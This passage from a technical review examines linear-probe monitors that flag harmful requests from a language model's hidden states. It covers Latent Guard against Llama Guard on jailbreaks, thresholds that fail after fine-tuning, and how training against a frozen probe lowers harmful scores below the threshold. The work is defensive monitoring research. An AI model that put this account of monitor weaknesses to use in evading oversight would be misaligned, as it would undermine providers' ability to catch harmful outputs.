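where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $d'=2$, a rotation of 35 degrees lowers AUROC only from 0.92 to 0.88. The probes did better than this formula predicts on the distilled models, where they kept 88 to 98% of the available separation instead of 82 to 86%. Part of the rotation may have been at right angles to the probe's weights, which would leave its scores unchanged.

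Directions for properties unrelated to safety rotated about as much as the harm direction during distillation, so the rotation was not specific to harm. The study shows that probes can still work after extensive retraining. It is weaker evidence about models that have stopped refusing harmful requests, because developers did not train these successors to comply with such requests and the study did not measure refusals.

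### Latent Guard

Zhao and colleagues built a monitor called Latent Guard, which checks whether the model's hidden state at the last token of a request is closer to those of harmful requests the model refused or to those of harmless requests it answered. If the request looks harmful, software can cut off the response. Of the token positions they examined, the last token of the request was the only one where hidden states grouped by harmfulness in all their models.

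Zhao and colleagues compared Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate guard model, on successful jailbreaks, harmful requests that the chat model had accepted, and harmless requests that it had refused. They describe Latent Guard's performance as comparable or better. On Qwen2, Latent Guard correctly classified 75% of jailbreaks that used persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard.

That comparison doesn't measure false alarms, because every persuasion prompt was harmful and a guard that flagged everything would have scored 100%. Zhao and colleagues also report good results on harmless requests that the chat model wrongly refused, so Latent Guard probably doesn't flag everything. But the test set contains only the chat model's mistakes, so it can't measure how often Latent Guard would raise false alarms on ordinary requests.

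When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions, the harmfulness signal changed little. This agrees with what Cao and colleagues found at the end of the request in their benign experiment. However, harmfulness directions can differ between categories of risk, so a guard built mostly from requests about weapons might miss requests about fraud.

### Why the old threshold fails

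If fine-tuning lowers every score by the same amount, AUROC stays the same, but harmful requests can end up below the old threshold.

This seems to have happened in many of Lee and colleagues' models. In 49 of the 72 cases, accuracy at the old threshold was 60% or lower, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was lowest in the cases where the scores had moved furthest.

They then reset the threshold in four of the models, using only benign prompts. The new threshold was the score that 95% of a set of 100 benign prompts fell below. On 200 harmful prompts and 100 other benign ones, accuracy ranged from 45 to 97%. Flagging every prompt would have given 67%, so the recalibrated probe was sometimes worse than no probe at all. The table shows the ranges over three training runs for three of the models:

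| Model | About 30% depth | About 45% | About 60% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81–89% | 79–87% | 69–77% | 72–74% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 96–97% | 88–91% | 72–75% | 63–70% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 84–94% | 81–92% | 45–73% | 76–83% |

Probes on the two earlier layers generally did better than those on the two later ones. A likely reason is that changes to the hidden states accumulate with depth, so an early probe receives inputs closer to those it was trained on.

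These results again come from prompts that Lee and colleagues used to train the probe. On new prompts in Llama, recalibration raised balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on harmful and benign prompts, from 60% to 71%. The probe flagged 4 to 9% of the benign prompts, which implies that it caught only about half of the harmful ones. Recalibration did not clearly help at the earliest layer in this test.

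Scores can also shift when developers use a probe as a training target. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), training against a frozen probe lowered the average scores of both harmful and benign answers until the harmful average fell below the threshold. The harmful signal remained linearly readable when the researchers retrained or continuously updated the probe. Providers should therefore be wary of training a model against the same probe they want to monitor it with.

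### Harmless requests that sound harmful

Even if scores don't shift, a threshold that works on one set of prompts may fail on another. At their default threshold, the base-model probes in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* flagged 59 to 81% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts and at most 3% of ordinary instructions. But they also flagged 29 to 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful. When applied to the distilled models, they flagged 38 to 68% of those benign prompts.

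Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more harmful requests. A threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19 to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench.

Cao and colleagues found a similar problem in their models before fine-tuning. The probe at the end of the request flagged only 27 to 51% of harmful requests from new sources, though it also flagged just 1 to 6% of harmless requests that sounded harmful. At the end of the template, it flagged 97 to 99% of the harmful requests and 47 to 83% of the harmless ones that sounded harmful. The probe therefore still needs a new threshold at the position where the signal best survives fine-tuning, and the near-perfect results on the original prompts are weak evidence of how the monitor would perform on real requests.

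### Choosing a layer and a threshold

A provider should choose the layer using harmless prompts that closely resemble harmful ones, because the layer that works best on easy prompts may not work best on these, as Balani and Panda found. The validation prompts should also come from sources the probe was not trained on. David and Fomin cite earlier work in which classifiers' AUROC was 8 to 16 points lower on entirely new datasets.

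The exact layer may matter less than these precautions. In the transfer study, the layer selected for Llama ranged from 12 to 23 of 32, depending on which group of XSTest prompts was used to select it. Using one fixed layer per model gave similar results. The layers on either side are still worth checking, because a sharp peak at a single layer is probably specific to the validation prompts. If several layers do equally well, Lee and colleagues' recalibration results are a reason to prefer the earlier ones, at least for a probe that reads the end of the prompt.

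AUROC is not enough to choose between monitors, because most requests to a real service are harmless. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful, and a monitor catches 80 of them. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, it also flags 495 harmless requests, so only 14% of its alarms are correct. If it still catches 80 with a false-alarm rate of 1%, it flags 99 harmless requests, and 45% of its alarms are correct. David and Fomin therefore report how many attacks their probes catch at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

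After each fine-tune, the provider should recalibrate the threshold and compare it with the old threshold on labelled prompts, because recalibration can reduce accuracy. When Lee and colleagues recalibrated the threshold for a model fine-tuned on benign data, balanced accuracy fell by 0.5 to 6.3 percentage points. A provider with labelled prompts can also retrain the probe. In Cao and colleagues' models with weakened refusals, a new probe at the end of the template recovered 67% of the original separation, compared with 38% for the frozen probe.

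### Who can use such a monitor

These methods suit a company that fine-tunes a model on a customer's data and then runs the model on the company's own servers. The company can read the hidden states and use them to decide whether to send the answer. The model computes those states anyway, so a basic probe adds almost no computation. David and Fomin's version temporarily adds a 29-token instruction after the user's message, reads the hidden state and then restores the model's stored computations, so the answer doesn't change.

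The provider can also use a probe to check a fine-tuned model before releasing it. Among versions of the same original model, Cao and colleagues found that less separation between harmful and benign requests at the end of the template was correlated with a larger rise in harmful compliance, with rank correlations of −0.69 to −0.93. The check doesn't require generating answers, but the same level of separation can mean different things in different models.

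A monitor that reads only requests cannot catch a model that gives harmful answers to harmless questions, as some models do after training on insecure code. The monitor also doesn't restore the model's refusals, so a provider that blocks an answer has to supply another response.

None of this constrains someone who holds the weights, because they can fine-tune the model and run it without the probe.
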